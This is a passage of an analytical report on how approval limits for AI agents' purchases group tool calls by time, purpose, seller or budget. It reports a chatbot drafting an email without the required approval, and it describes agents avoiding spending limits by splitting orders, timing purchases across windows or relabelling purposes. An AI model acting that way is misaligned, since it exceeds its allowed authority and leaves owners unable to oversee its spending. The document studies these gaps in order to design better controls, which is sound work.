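Commercial products vary widely in what one approval covers. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five of them in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that required permission, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In Claude Cowork, permission to read or delete files in a folder lasted for the whole session. The user could not withdraw it, and it still applied if they reopened the session later. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although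 it was set to "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their original prompt.

Approvals can differ in scope even within one product. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the approval covers that command in all future sessions in that code repository, while a similar approval for editing files ends with the session. Wang and colleagues warn that every "always allow" expands the set of permitted actions and that nothing shrinks it again.

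Problems arise when an approval covers more or less than the unit that triggered the request. Suppose the firm applies its $1,000 limit to the running total for the office fit-out, and the agent stops to ask before buying desks that would bring the total to $1,640. If the owner approves only the desks, the total stays above $1,000 and the agent has to ask about every later item in the fit-out, down to a $12 packet of screws. If the approval covers everything the agent buys that week, it also covers purchases the owner never considered.

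Zhou and Zhang propose something in between. They observe that several tool calls may carry out one decision that the user has already approved, in which case a new call within the scope of that decision doesn't need a new approval. They suggest grouping related operations into one clearly scoped request and reusing the approval for as long as its conditions hold. In the example, the owner could approve the fit-out up to $2,500. After the monitors and desks, $860 would remain, so the agent could buy the $690 chairs without asking. (If several agents shared the allowance, each would have to reserve its part before spending.)

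Zhou and Zhang propose this as a research direction and have not tested it. This kind of approval needs the same parts as a grouping rule, including a linking criterion. The system has to count the chairs as part of the fit-out but not the printer paper, even though the paper comes from the same seller as the monitors.

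## Grouping by time

Time is the easiest criterion for linking calls. Every call has a timestamp, so software can group calls without knowing what the agent is buying, from whom or why. The software adds up everything the agent does within a period and compares the total with the limit.

There are four common kinds of period. A calendar window starts and ends at fixed times, such as midnight or the first of the month. A rolling window covers a fixed length of time before each new call. With a 24-hour window, a purchase at 3 p.m. on Tuesday counts together with everything since 3 p.m. on Monday. A session covers one stretch of work and ends after a set time or a set period of inactivity. The fourth kind, "since the last approval", has no fixed length. The total grows until the principal approves something, then resets to zero.

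### Bursts and slow spending

Suppose an agent can spend up to $1,000 a day without approval, and it spends $1,000 at 23:50 and another $1,000 at 00:10. With a calendar window, the total resets at midnight, so the agent can spend $2,000 in 20 minutes without asking. A rolling 24-hour window includes both payments, so the agent has to ask before making the second.

More generally, let *L* be the limit and *T* the length of the window. In a stretch of time of length *H*, the most an agent can spend without asking is:

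- with a calendar window, *L* × (⌈*H*/*T*⌉ + 1)
- with a rolling window, *L* × ⌈*H*/*T*⌉

The brackets mean "round up". The rolling figure is smaller because the stretch divides into ⌈*H*/*T*⌉ pieces no longer than *T*, each containing at most *L*. A calendar window allows one more *L* because the stretch can begin just before one window ends and finish just after another begins.

That extra *L* doubles the spending possible in 20 minutes, but it hardly matters over a month, when the two maximums are $31,000 and $30,000. Neither kind of window stops an agent from spending $1,000 every day indefinitely. Adding a second, longer window, with a limit of $5,000 in any 30 days, reduces the most the agent can spend in a year without asking from $365,000 to $65,000. But this still limits only the rate of spending, so a slow enough project will fit under it.

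When sessions end after inactivity, an agent's pauses determine which actions are grouped together. With a 30-minute timeout, an agent that pauses for half an hour after every $1,000 could spend $48,000 in a day. If it never pauses, the session never ends, and all its unrelated work counts toward the same total.

Counting since the last approval does catch slow spending, because the agent can never spend more than *L* between approvals, however long it takes. But even a careful agent making small, unrelated purchases will eventually reach the limit, and it will then ask the owner about whichever purchase comes last.

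### The purchasing log by day and by week

The table groups the purchasing log by calendar day and by rolling seven-day period. The limit is $1,000 in money charged. The owner approves every request, and the system treats the retry in call 8 as a new purchase.

| Period | Does an approval reset the total? | Agent asks before | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar day | No | Desks, paper | Paper | Subscription |
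| Calendar day | Yes | Desks | None | Subscription |
| Seven rolling days | No | Everything after the monitors | Paper, ticket, plumber, retry | None |
| Seven rolling days | Yes | Desks, ticket | Ticket | Subscription |

Grouping by calendar day with a reset looks best. The agent asks once, about the desks, when the total would reach $1,640. The owner hears nothing about the chairs on Tuesday, so she never sees the full $2,330. But the request about the desks gives her a chance to ask what else the agent is planning.

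This good result depends on the agent buying the monitors and the desks on the same morning. Suppose it had bought the desks on Tuesday and the chairs on Wednesday at 10:00. On Monday, the monitors and the printer paper would come to $1,020, so the agent would ask about the paper. On Wednesday, the chairs and the conference ticket would come to $1,340, so it would ask about the ticket. The owner would answer two questions about purchases she didn't care about, and the fit-out would go through without her approval.

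A rolling seven-day window would catch the fit-out on either schedule. Without a reset, though, the total stays above $1,000 from Monday morning onward, so the agent asks about everything. By 10:00 the following Monday, the monitors and desks have dropped out of the window, but the paper, chairs, ticket and plumber still add up to $1,780. The agent therefore asks about the subscription too, but only by luck, and its request would show a $95 charge taking the week's spending to $1,875. The owner couldn't tell from those figures that she was about to commit to $1,140.

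With a reset, the number of requests falls from seven to two. After the owner approves the desks, the paper and chairs bring the new total to $830, and the ticket takes it to $1,480, which triggers a needless request. The subscription goes through the following week. A middle option is for an approval to remove only the approved call from the total. The $880 for the monitors would then still count, so the printer paper would trigger a request at $1,020, a few hours after the owner approved the desks.

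A longer window would be a poor way to catch the subscription. At $95 a month, the subscription alone takes eleven payments to pass $1,000, so the window would have to be longer than ten months, and the agent would ask with only two payments left. Counting money committed catches the subscription at call 7 under all four rules.

### Windows and sessions in agent products

Cobo sells a cryptocurrency wallet for AI agents, and its documentation describes rolling windows of one hour, 24 hours, seven days and 30 days. Each window can limit dollars, tokens or the number of transactions, and a transfer must satisfy every window that applies. Combining windows limits both bursts and slow spending.

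The wallet asks the owner to review any single transfer above a separate threshold, but it rejects a transfer that would break a rolling limit without asking the owner. It then tells the agent the current total, the limit and when there will be room again, so the agent can decide whether to wait, reduce the amount or tell the user. If the agent waits or reduces the amount, it can finish a task whose total exceeds the limit without the owner hearing about it. MetaMask's wallet avoids this by requesting approval when a transaction would break its 24-hour limit.

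Cobo's wallet has a smaller flaw in how it measures a transfer's size. If it can't get a current price for the token, it skips the dollar cap on single transactions and lets the transfer proceed.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses sessions instead. Its *Create a payment session* describes a session as a period with an expiry time and an optional spending cap. The service denies further payments once either limit is reached. The documentation's example allows $100 in 60 minutes. A session can last from 15 minutes to eight hours, according to *Create Payment Session* in the manual for paws, a package that connects the R programming language to AWS. The monitors and the chairs in the purchasing log are 25 hours apart, so no session could cover both.

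The cap also applies to only one session. Anyone who can open another session gets another $100 to spend, and AWS offers a command-line option that opens or reuses one automatically. If an agent's software opened a new $100 session every hour, the agent could spend $2,400 a day. This may be acceptable for the use AWS has in mind, where agents pay for data and online tools during a job. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes each session as tied to a single interaction with an agent. In that case, the session serves as a proxy for a task, and the cap works if the task fits within one session.

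Some session budgets need a person to act. Fitkin reports in *Prompts Don't Create Control. Systems Do* that Anthropic added budgets to its managed agents in August 2026. When a session reaches its budget, it pauses until someone changes the budget.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day. The daily budget catches sustained high use, while the task budget catches work that piles up inside a single user request. To apply a task budget, the software must know which request each call belongs to, which it can't determine from the time alone.

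### Counting since the last authentication

European contactless card payments are a well-known example of counting since the last approval. Normally a payer must prove their identity in two ways, for example with a card and PIN. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets banks skip this for contactless payments of up to €50. Article 11 also limits contactless payments made since the payer last authenticated to a total of €150 or to five in a row.

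The European Banking Authority (EBA) says that a bank needs to apply only one of the two counters, although many people read the rule as requiring both. A bank that limits the number of payments could therefore allow five payments of €50, or €250 in total, and a bank that limits the total amount could allow 150 payments of €1.

Neither counter resets as time passes. Vivid Money's *What are the limits for contactless payments?* gives the example of a customer who makes seven contactless payments of €20 in January. An eighth in February fails because it would bring the total to €160, above the €150 limit. The customer then has to make a payment with the PIN, which resets the total. Vivid includes the new payment in the total, as the formula *R* + *q* > *L* does. Article 11 mentions only the "previous" payments, so a literal reading would allow one more payment on top of the €150.

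The counters make sense if the worry is a stolen card, because they limit what a thief can spend before needing the PIN. The reset also makes sense, because entering the PIN to buy a coffee is good evidence that the rightful owner still has the card, whatever the previous payments were for.

The reset is much less suitable for an AI agent. Suppose an agent has spent $990 since the last approval and asks to buy $20 of printer paper. The owner glances at the request and says yes, and the agent can now spend another $1,000 without asking. But we can't infer from this that the owner would approve the other $990 or the next $1,000. If an approval resets a total, the owner should at least see what the total consists of.

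Article 14 of the regulation has a separate rule for subscriptions. The payer must authenticate when setting up a series of equal payments to the same payee, and the bank can then let the later payments through. A similar rule for agents would stop the subscription at call 7.

Article 11 still applies in the EU. The Council of the EU adopted its position on new payments legislation on 29 October 2026. A few days later, Berryman (2026) pointed out in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to vote and nothing was law yet. The legislation keeps strong authentication and calls for the EBA to update the detailed standards, according to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*.

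The UK has gone further by removing its fixed limits, which were £100 for each contactless payment and counters of £300 or five payments. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that the financial regulator removed them all on 19 March 2026 and let banks set their own. Lewis Silkin's *FCA consults on removing contactless payment limit* (2025) explains that the regulator proposed letting banks skip authentication whenever they judged a payment to be low risk. That approach relies on banks being good at spotting fraud, and they have years of data on it. An agent's owner has much less data for judging which purchases are unusual.

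### When to check the total

A system can also check a running total too early. The insurer in the first section checked $210,000 of losses against its $250,000 limit before another $75,000 arrived. Kurady and colleagues call this "threshold laundering" and distinguish it from the three $90 purchases, where there was no check on the daily total. The insurer already has the right check and only needs to repeat it on the final figure before issuing the quote.

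Kurady and colleagues argue that running the check last works for one quantity but not for several that become final at different times. In insurance, the losses are known after the documents arrive, the premium after pricing, and the insurer's exposure after any amendments to the policy. No single check early in the process can use the final values of all three, so the system has to recheck them all before it commits to anything.

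The late claim also shows that a time window should use the date an event happened, not the date its record arrived. The $75,000 loss belonged in the total because it fell within the past five years. Similarly, if a Monday purchase reaches the ledger on Tuesday and the system uses the arrival date, Monday's total will be too low and Tuesday's too high.

Purchases are harder to recheck than insurance quotes, because once the agent has paid, the owner can no longer refuse a higher final price. It is safer to count the most a purchase could cost and release whatever the agent doesn't spend. This is easier where the payment system takes a maximum in advance, and The Paypers reports that AWS now supports one that does.

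Simultaneous payments cause a similar problem. Suppose the total is $400 and an agent sends two $500 payments at the same moment. Each payment alone would bring the total to $900, which is under the limit, so both go through and the total reaches $1,400. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the first $500 before it checks the second payment. According to CloudThat, a cloud consulting firm, AWS does this within its payment sessions.

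Even a perfectly timed check can use too little history. Kurady and colleagues say that a system should never judge compliance from a limited window if the policy covers the whole sequence. For example, an owner may want to approve any project above $1,000, however long it takes. A seven-day spending total will match the project's cost only when all of the project's spending, and no other spending, falls within those seven days.

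### How well pauses mark the end of a task

Researchers who study web searches have tried to measure how often a stretch of time matches a task. They wanted to know which of a person's searches belonged to the same task, and the usual shortcut was to assume that a long enough pause meant the person had moved on to something else.

Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the session timeout*, tested this on a major search engine's queries, which human editors had sorted into tasks. They tried timeouts of different lengths, and for each one, at least 30% of the task boundaries it marked were wrong.

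One reason is that people switch back and forth between tasks. Jones and Klinkner found that 17% of tasks were interleaved with others and that 20% were part of a hierarchy of larger and smaller tasks. In *Finding task boundaries in search logs*, Linden (2008) called the number of people working on several tasks at once surprising. In the purchasing log, the printer paper likewise falls between the desks and the chairs.

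With a better method, timing alone can identify sessions, which are periods of activity rather than single tasks. *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (2006) describes a method that adapts to each person's bursts of activity instead of using one timeout for everyone. On AOL search logs, it matched human judgments of where sessions began and ended with 98% accuracy. But someone can plan a holiday and look up a tax form in the same session, so timing shows fairly reliably when people stop working but is much worse at showing when they change tasks.

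Jones and Klinkner identified tasks more accurately when they also used the content of the searches. Their software checked whether two searches shared words or returned similar results, and whether people often made one after the other, as they might with "new york hairdresser" and "tribeca salon". Accuracy rose to as much as 92% for finding the boundaries between small tasks, and to between 89% and 97% for deciding whether two searches belonged together.

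Later work has kept the idea of tasks within tasks. *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach* (2017) points out that booking a trip or buying a house involves long searches with distinct stages and changing goals. Its method builds a tree of tasks and subtasks from the searches, without needing their number in advance. Someone setting an approval limit would still have to choose the level of the tree at which to total the spending.

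These studies examined people, and timeouts would probably work less well for agents. A person usually pauses to think or do something else, whereas an agent may pause because a website is slow. An agent may also run a dozen unrelated jobs at once. If two agents like South's advertising agent worked on different campaigns at the same time, their calls would have nearly identical timestamps and would differ only in the instructions behind them.

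## Grouping by shared purpose

Grouping by purpose combines calls that serve the same goal or plan. The monitors, desks and chairs in the purchasing log form one unit because they are all for equipping the office, even though the agent bought them from three sellers over two days. The printer paper is not part of that unit, although the agent bought it on the same day as the monitors and from the same seller.

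Of the five linking criteria, shared purpose comes closest to what a principal cares about, because people mostly decide on goals, such as whether to fit out the office or send someone to a conference. Grouping by purpose also works when schedules change. Moving the desks to Tuesday spoiled the daily total in the last section, but it doesn't change the total for the fit-out.

Grouping actions by shared purpose has two difficulties. Every purpose is part of a larger one, so someone has to choose how broadly to define the purpose. And the software that checks the limit can't observe a purpose, so it has to get that information from another source.

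### The purchasing log at three levels

The table groups the log by single item, by project and by the running of the whole office. The totals are for money committed, and the resent subscription order is treated as a repeat of the first. The assumption is that the owner approves every request and that approval does not reset the total.

| Level of purpose | Largest total | Agent asks before | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
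|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single item (desks) | $1,140 | Subscription | None | Fit-out |
| Project (fit-out) | $2,330 | Desks, chairs, subscription | None | None |
| Running the office (everything but the conference ticket) | $3,910 | Desks, paper, chairs, plumber, subscription | Paper, plumber | None |

Grouping by single item works the same as a limit on single calls. With the widest grouping, the total passes $1,000 on the first morning, and the agent asks about nearly everything afterward. Grouping by project gives the right result in every case, but only because the log's "Purpose" column already groups items the way the owner would.

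Someone could also reasonably group the purchases at a level in between, with the monitors under computer equipment ($880) and the desks and chairs under furniture ($1,450). The agent would then ask once about the fit-out, before buying the chairs, when it had already spent $1,640. The owner would see a request for $1,450 and might not realize that the monitors were part of the same fit-out.

### Who says what a call is for

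A payment request normally includes a seller and an amount, but no purpose. A purpose label could come from the user's original instruction, from the agent, or from a separate model that classifies what the agent is doing. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that tie an agent's permissions to its task or plan, and all three sources appear among them. These systems mostly use the information to decide what an agent may do, but a grouping rule could use it to decide which payments to add up.

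The original instruction has the advantage that nothing the agent reads later can change it. Conseca, one of the systems in the survey, derives its policies only from context that someone has designated as trusted. But an instruction can cover too little or too much to define one action. If an owner asks for monitors on Monday and chairs on Tuesday, she splits the fit-out across two instructions, while telling the agent to "handle our purchasing" puts the whole log under one. Some instructions are also hard to interpret, leaving the agent to work out how much authority it has. South gives the examples of a scanned invoice with a voice command and a forwarded email thread.

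The agent has more information about its own plan than anyone else. The MiniScope system selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs, and the DRIFT system sets out an expected sequence of calls and can revise it during the work. A grouping rule could treat each plan as a unit, compare its estimated cost with the limit, and require the owner's approval before the first purchase, which a running total can't do. However, Zhou and Zhang point out that plans are often incomplete at the start, because the agent discovers what it needs along the way. If the agent can revise its plan freely, it can also move a purchase from one unit to another.

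A related problem is that permissions fitted to a plan take the plan for granted. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the user's own system, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the first would do the job with less. They therefore suggest that the agent look for a good enough plan within its existing authority:

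*π* ∈ Π such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

Here Π is the set of plans that do the job well enough, *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* needs, and *G* is the set of permissions the agent already has. The agent would ask for more only if every plan in Π needs a permission outside *G*.

Preferring plans within the agent's existing authority is sensible for access to data, but it would work badly with a spending limit on single calls. Suppose one seller offers the desks and chairs as a $1,450 package. Buying the package needs approval, but ordering the desks and chairs separately for the same total doesn't. An agent with this preference will choose the separate orders, even if it isn't trying to avoid the owner. If the limit applies to the total for the purpose, both plans need approval and the agent gains nothing by splitting the purchase.

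The third source is a separate model. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each call contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang caution that a call can be relevant to the task without being authorized. A $5,000 desk is relevant to fitting out an office, but the user may not have approved it. A separate model must also be told which level of purpose to use. Otherwise, it could justify either answer when asked whether the monitors and the chairs serve the same purpose.

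Even a fairly accurate model would make mistakes on a short log. The seven distinct purchases in the log form 21 pairs. A model that classified 95% of these pairs correctly, roughly the accuracy of the software that sorted web searches into tasks, would get about one wrong. This is only an illustration, because purchases may be easier or harder to sort than searches.

It seems best to let the agent say which of the owner's existing projects a purchase belongs to, but require approval to create a new project with its own $1,000 limit. This applies a distinction Zhou and Zhang make between information that settles a choice within existing authority and information that would extend that authority. If an agent has permission to send a report to a partner's contact, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice, but an instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't give the agent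 permission to do so.

The label also has to stay with the work when the agent hands part of it to another agent or service. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the mail service receives only a general permission to send mail. The service checks that permission correctly but would still deliver to Bob. Similarly, if a second agent buys the chairs and its payment request isn't labeled as part of the fit-out, the software may start a new total at zero.

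### Splitting purchases in public procurement

Public officials often face lighter rules for small purchases, so governments have had to define when several purchases count as one. In the United States, *13.003 Policy* (2025) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) forbids agencies from splitting a requirement worth more than a threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" use simplified procedures or avoid the rules that apply above the threshold. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for US defense buyers, describes the prohibition in similar terms.

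The word "merely" makes the buyer's motive decisive. The agent used different sellers because they sell different things, so the fit-out would probably pass this test. An approval limit that copied the US rule would catch deliberate splitting but miss splitting that comes from normal planning. The provision also doesn't explain how to tell one requirement from two.

The result also matters under European Union law. Article 5 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) forbids authorities to choose a method of valuing a purchase with the intention of escaping the directive. It also forbids them to subdivide a purchase "with the effect of" escaping it, even unintentionally, unless they have objective reasons.

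The directive lets an authority divide a building project or a purchase of similar supplies into lots under separate contracts, but the authority has to add up the estimated value of all the lots when it checks the threshold. This would suit an AI agent, which often has good reasons to place separate orders but can still count them together when checking whether it needs approval.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Commission v Germany* (2012), the municipality of Niedernhausen renovated a public building in phases for budgetary reasons. The Court still ruled against Germany. According to a journal note, *ECJ Decides on the Arbitrary Separation of Uniform Service Contracts* (2012), an authority breaks the law if it splits the architects' work on a single construction project into several contracts and awards them without a Europe-wide tender. An annual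 budget can be a good reason to pay for a project in stages, but it does not divide the work into separate projects.

An earlier directive, quoted in a judgment published by BAILII, a free online library of British and Irish law, defines a "work" as the outcome of building works that is "sufficient of itself to fulfil an economic or technical function". A rule for purchases could borrow this test to help choose the level of grouping, using the smallest group that is useful by itself. Desks aren't much use without chairs, so the two would belong together. The office can function without the conference ticket, so the ticket would be separate. It's less clear whether the monitors belong with the desks, since they would also work on the old ones.

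Article 5 has several other rules that an approval limit could adapt:

- **Estimate first.** The authority values the whole purchase when it starts the procedure, including any options and renewals. An agent that did the same would ask about the fit-out before buying the monitors.
- **Exempt small parts.** An authority can award small lots without the full procedure, as long as they make up no more than 20% of the total value. For the fit-out, 20% would be $466. None of the three purchases is that small, but the agent could buy a packet of screws without asking again.
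- **Count open-ended commitments.** A service contract with no end date and no total price counts as 48 monthly payments. If the $95 subscription had no end date, it would count as $4,560.
- **Add up across departments.** An authority made up of several units has to count their purchases together, unless a unit is independently responsible for its own procurement. Two agents that buy for the same project would therefore share a total.

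### One theft or several

California's criminal law has for decades used a test of purpose to decide whether several small thefts count as one larger, more serious theft. Helen Bailey received welfare payments for her two children. She told the county that the man living with her was a lodger, and later that he had moved out, when they were living as a couple. She received $3,064 in payments of less than $200 each, when $200 was the line between petty and grand theft. Chief Justice Gibson (1961) held in *People v. Bailey* that she had committed one grand theft, because small takings count together if they come from "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan".

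Jeffrey Whitmer managed a motorcycle dealership and arranged 20 fraudulent sales to invented buyers on 13 dates, which cost the dealership more than $250,000. He argued that the sales were all part of one scheme and so made up one theft. In the California Supreme Court's *People v. Whitmer* (2014), the majority held that separate acts of theft can be separate crimes even within a single overarching scheme. Bailey had told one lie and then collected the payments, whereas Whitmer had prepared new paperwork for each sale. (The ruling didn't apply to Whitmer himself, who could have only one conviction, because lower courts had followed a more lenient rule for decades.)

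Justice Liu agreed because using the same method each time doesn't show a single impulse, but he admitted that Bailey's conduct could just as easily be described as many acts, one for each payment she accepted. In his dissent, Justice Rushing warned against giving separate acts too much weight. He imagined a thief who takes a carton of two dozen $1,000 watches. If the carton breaks and the thief has to put the watches in a sack one by one, counting acts would turn one crime into 24 and raise the maximum sentence from three years to more than 15. The number of tool calls an agent makes to complete a purchase can be just as accidental.

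In *People v. Jaska* (2011), Justice Aaron had to decide whether an office manager had committed one theft or five. Joyce Jaska had taken money from her company through petty cash, two credit cards, the payroll and a car lease. The court upheld five convictions. *People v. Smith* (California Court of Appeal, 2026) explains that there was evidence Jaska stole whenever the need or occasion arose. A person can have the same kind of intention many times without having one plan.

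That distinction matters for labels such as "Restock". If the office buys $140 of paper every month, the eighth order brings the total for that label to $1,120, and the agent asks for approval. Under the reasoning in *Jaska*, the orders are separate decisions of the same kind, so the request is unnecessary. Article 5 would support the request, because it adds up regular contracts of the same type over twelve months. An owner who might negotiate a yearly price for $1,680 of paper would want the orders added up this way, but one who only wants to hear about new projects would not.

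A shared purpose can also join acts that are far apart in time. In a 1982 case that Aaron discusses, an employee of Paramount Studios submitted false invoices for three years and received more than $472,000. Prosecutors charged one theft for each calendar year. The court reduced the three charges to one because nothing suggested that he had made a new plan each year. Rushing mentions older cases that went further and treated repeated thefts from an employer as one because the thief wanted satisfaction for bad treatment. He thought this reasoning was debatable. A grievance may never end, so a group based on it could grow indefinitely, like one based on "running the office".

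Courts, like software, can't observe intentions, so they infer them from other facts. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2356* (2022) describes a bill to write the *Bailey* test into the theft statute, with a threshold of $950. According to the California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Organized Retail Crime Laws* (2024), a later law lists evidence that may show a single plan: the same people carried out the thefts, the thefts were substantially similar, or they took place within 90 days. Another bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1794*, mentions the type of property, the location and the method. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Graves*, prosecutors had combined 51 petty thefts from Target into one grand theft.

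In November 2024, California's voters changed the law so that, in many theft cases, prosecutors can add up the value of several thefts to reach $950 without proving a single intention or plan (California Department of Justice, *Proposition 36*, 2024). Couzens, a retired judge, reads the new section in *Proposition 36* (2024) as requiring no common victim or date either, as long as the thefts are part of a single case. This makes the total much easier to prove, but it may include thefts that have nothing to do with each other.

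### Agents that relabel their work

One objection to grouping by purpose is that the agent can avoid the limit by changing the label. Suppose it files the monitors under "Software" ($880), the desks under "Office fit-out" ($760) and the chairs under "Restock" ($830 with the printer paper). Each total is under the limit, so the agent completes the $2,330 fit-out without asking. It needn't be trying to deceive anyone, since many people would file monitors and software together.

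A fixed list of labels limits the damage the agent can do without asking. With *k* labels and a limit of *L* for each, it can spend at most *k* × *L* without approval, or $5,000 for the five purposes in the log. If the agent can create labels itself, there is no maximum. The owner can set a lower maximum by also limiting the total across all labels, but this causes some needless escalations.

The system could also make labels harder to change by recording each one before the agent spends anything and requiring approval to move a purchase to a different label. A separate model could check the labels without seeing the limit or the totals, so it couldn't favor a label for avoiding an approval request. These measures would help against an agent that changes labels to get its work done, but the agent and the checking model could still make the same honest mistake about the monitors.

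It may be more effective to set a default for when the label is in doubt. The European rule requires an objective justification for any division that brings a purchase below the threshold. An approval system could likewise count similar purchases within 90 days together unless the agent gave a reason for separating them that would make sense without the limit. A good reason would be that the monitors are for a different office, which the owner could check. Buying them from a different shop would explain the separate order, but it wouldn't show that the owner had a separate decision to make.

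These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. An agent can change a label by writing a different word, but if it buys from another seller or pays from another account, it changes the transaction itself and leaves a record that it doesn't control.

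## Grouping by shared counterparty or shared resource

Every payment has a recipient and a source account, and software can read both from the transaction instead of asking the agent. It can therefore add up an agent's calls by counterparty, such as a seller or customer, or by resource, such as a budget or dataset.

An owner who wants to hear about the office fit-out is thinking of a project. Grouping actions by seller or budget identifies that project only to the extent that its actions share a seller or budget that other projects don't use.

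### The purchasing log by seller and by budget

The table groups the log both ways, on the same assumptions as the table for purpose. The totals count money committed, approval doesn't reset them, and the retry is a repeat.

| Grouping | Largest total | Agent asks before | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, by name | $1,140 (Cloud) | Paper, subscription | Paper | Fit-out |
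| Seller, with South and East combined | $1,450 (South and East) | Paper, chairs, subscription | Paper | None |
| Budget | $2,630 (Facilities) | Desks, chairs, plumber, subscription | Plumber | None |

Grouping by seller works poorly. In the first week, the agent asks the owner to approve only a $140 purchase of printer paper, because the paper and the monitors both come from North and together cost $1,020. The fit-out goes through without approval because the agent spread it over three sellers.

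If the software has a record that South and East have the same owner, it adds the cost of the desks and chairs together and asks for approval before buying the chairs, which would bring the total to $1,450. This helps, but the total still leaves out the monitors.

With grouping by budget, the agent first asks about the fit-out before buying the desks, at a Facilities total of $1,640, and asks again before buying the chairs, at $2,330. It then asks about the plumber, at $2,630. Because the total never goes down, the agent would also have to ask before buying a light bulb in December, unless the total reset periodically or the owner had approved an allowance.

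The budget rule works here because the firm happened to pay for the whole fit-out from Facilities. If it had charged the monitors to IT, the agent would have asked only before the chairs, at $1,450.

### Limits for each seller

A limit for each seller makes more sense when the principal is worried about the seller. An owner might fear that a crook will send the agent many small fake invoices, or that the firm will come to depend on one supplier. The charity director who didn't want to pester donors needed a count of messages to each donor, which is also a total per counterparty. A rule could also add up what one recipient has learned, using the kind of history kept by GAAP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey that records what an agent has disclosed across separate tasks.

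Separate limits for each seller add up, just as separate limits for each purpose do. With the six sellers in the log, the agent could spend $6,000 without asking, and more if it can choose new sellers.

The way a system combines its policies can make this worse. *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol for agents in which each policy can set a maximum payment, permitted recipients, operating hours and other conditions. An agent can have many policies, and the system approves a payment if any one of them allows it. Wang gives limits for individual vendors as one use for multiple policies.

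One policy might allow payments of up to $1,000 to South, and another might allow the same for East. The desks pass under the South policy and the chairs under the East policy, so neither policy checks the $1,450 total against a limit. The owner can't fix this by adding a third policy that caps the two sellers together, because the first two would still allow the payments. Under this design, a new policy can only let the agent do more. In Cobo's wallet, by contrast, a transfer must satisfy every spending window that applies, so each extra limit makes the rules stricter.

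AESP also has daily, weekly and monthly limits, but it totals spending by agent and currency rather than by seller. If the East policy had a weekly limit of $1,000, that limit would apply to everything the agent spent that week. By Tuesday morning that is $1,780, so the agent would have to ask about the chairs. The request would be useful to the owner, but it would come from grouping by time. The agent would have to ask even if it had never bought anything else from East, which a reader of the policy might not expect. The protocol also doesn't convert between currencies, so an agent with a $1,000 limit in each of two currencies can spend up to both limits.

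AESP's optional review of the first payment under a policy is more useful for this purpose. If each seller had its own policy, the owner would review the first payment to every new seller, and an agent couldn't avoid a limit by switching to a seller she had never heard of. In the purchasing log, though, this would mean six requests in eight days, and none would show the cost of the fit-out.

### Deciding who is the same party

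To total purchases by seller, the software has to identify each seller, and names are an unreliable way to do that. One company can trade under several names, and an online marketplace can put hundreds of unrelated sellers behind one name. If the firm bought everything in the log through a single marketplace and the software recorded only the marketplace's name, grouping by seller would combine every purchase in the log into one total.

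Payment addresses can be a worse way to identify a seller. AESP's strongest privacy setting creates a new cryptocurrency address for every transaction, so that outsiders can't easily connect an agent's payments. A seller that used this setting would look like a new payee each time. A running total kept by address would start from zero at every purchase, and every purchase would need the owner's approval because its address would not be on the approved list.

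US banks have dealt with this problem for decades because they must report large cash transactions to the government. The Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972. In 1987 it added a requirement to combine related transactions because people were splitting theirs to avoid a report, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, the congressional audit office.

The current US regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately across all its domestic branches, so depositing $6,000 at each of two branches doesn't avoid a report. Splitting the deposits between two banks might avoid one, because each bank counts only its own transactions.

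"By" and "on behalf of" link transactions in two different ways. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives an example of each. In the first, a man deposits $5,000 in his own account and later that day deposits $6,000 in his employer's account. The money belongs to two parties, but the same person made both deposits, so the bank must report the combined $11,000.

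In the second example, employees of two companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 for their employers. The bank knows that the companies have the same owner, share an address and continually mix their funds. It should report $11,000 too, because it has concluded that the deposits are really on behalf of one person.

FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. To overcome that presumption, the bank needs other evidence, such as the businesses having the same staff and address, or one repeatedly paying the other's expenses.

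FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), an earlier ruling, gives an example of enough evidence to combine the transactions of separate businesses. One man owned three businesses that sold and serviced ATMs, each with its own tax number and bank account. When one account couldn't cover a withdrawal, the money came from the others, and one account paid the employees of all three. FinCEN told the bank to add the three businesses' cash transactions together.

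Under this test, the agent's software would treat South and East as separate unless it knew more than who owned them, and the fit-out would go through. That is reasonable for cash reporting, which tracks whose money it is. But the owner of the small firm wants to know whether the desks and chairs are one project, and that doesn't depend on whether South and East share a payroll. If she were worried about depending on one supplier, common ownership alone might be enough reason to combine them.

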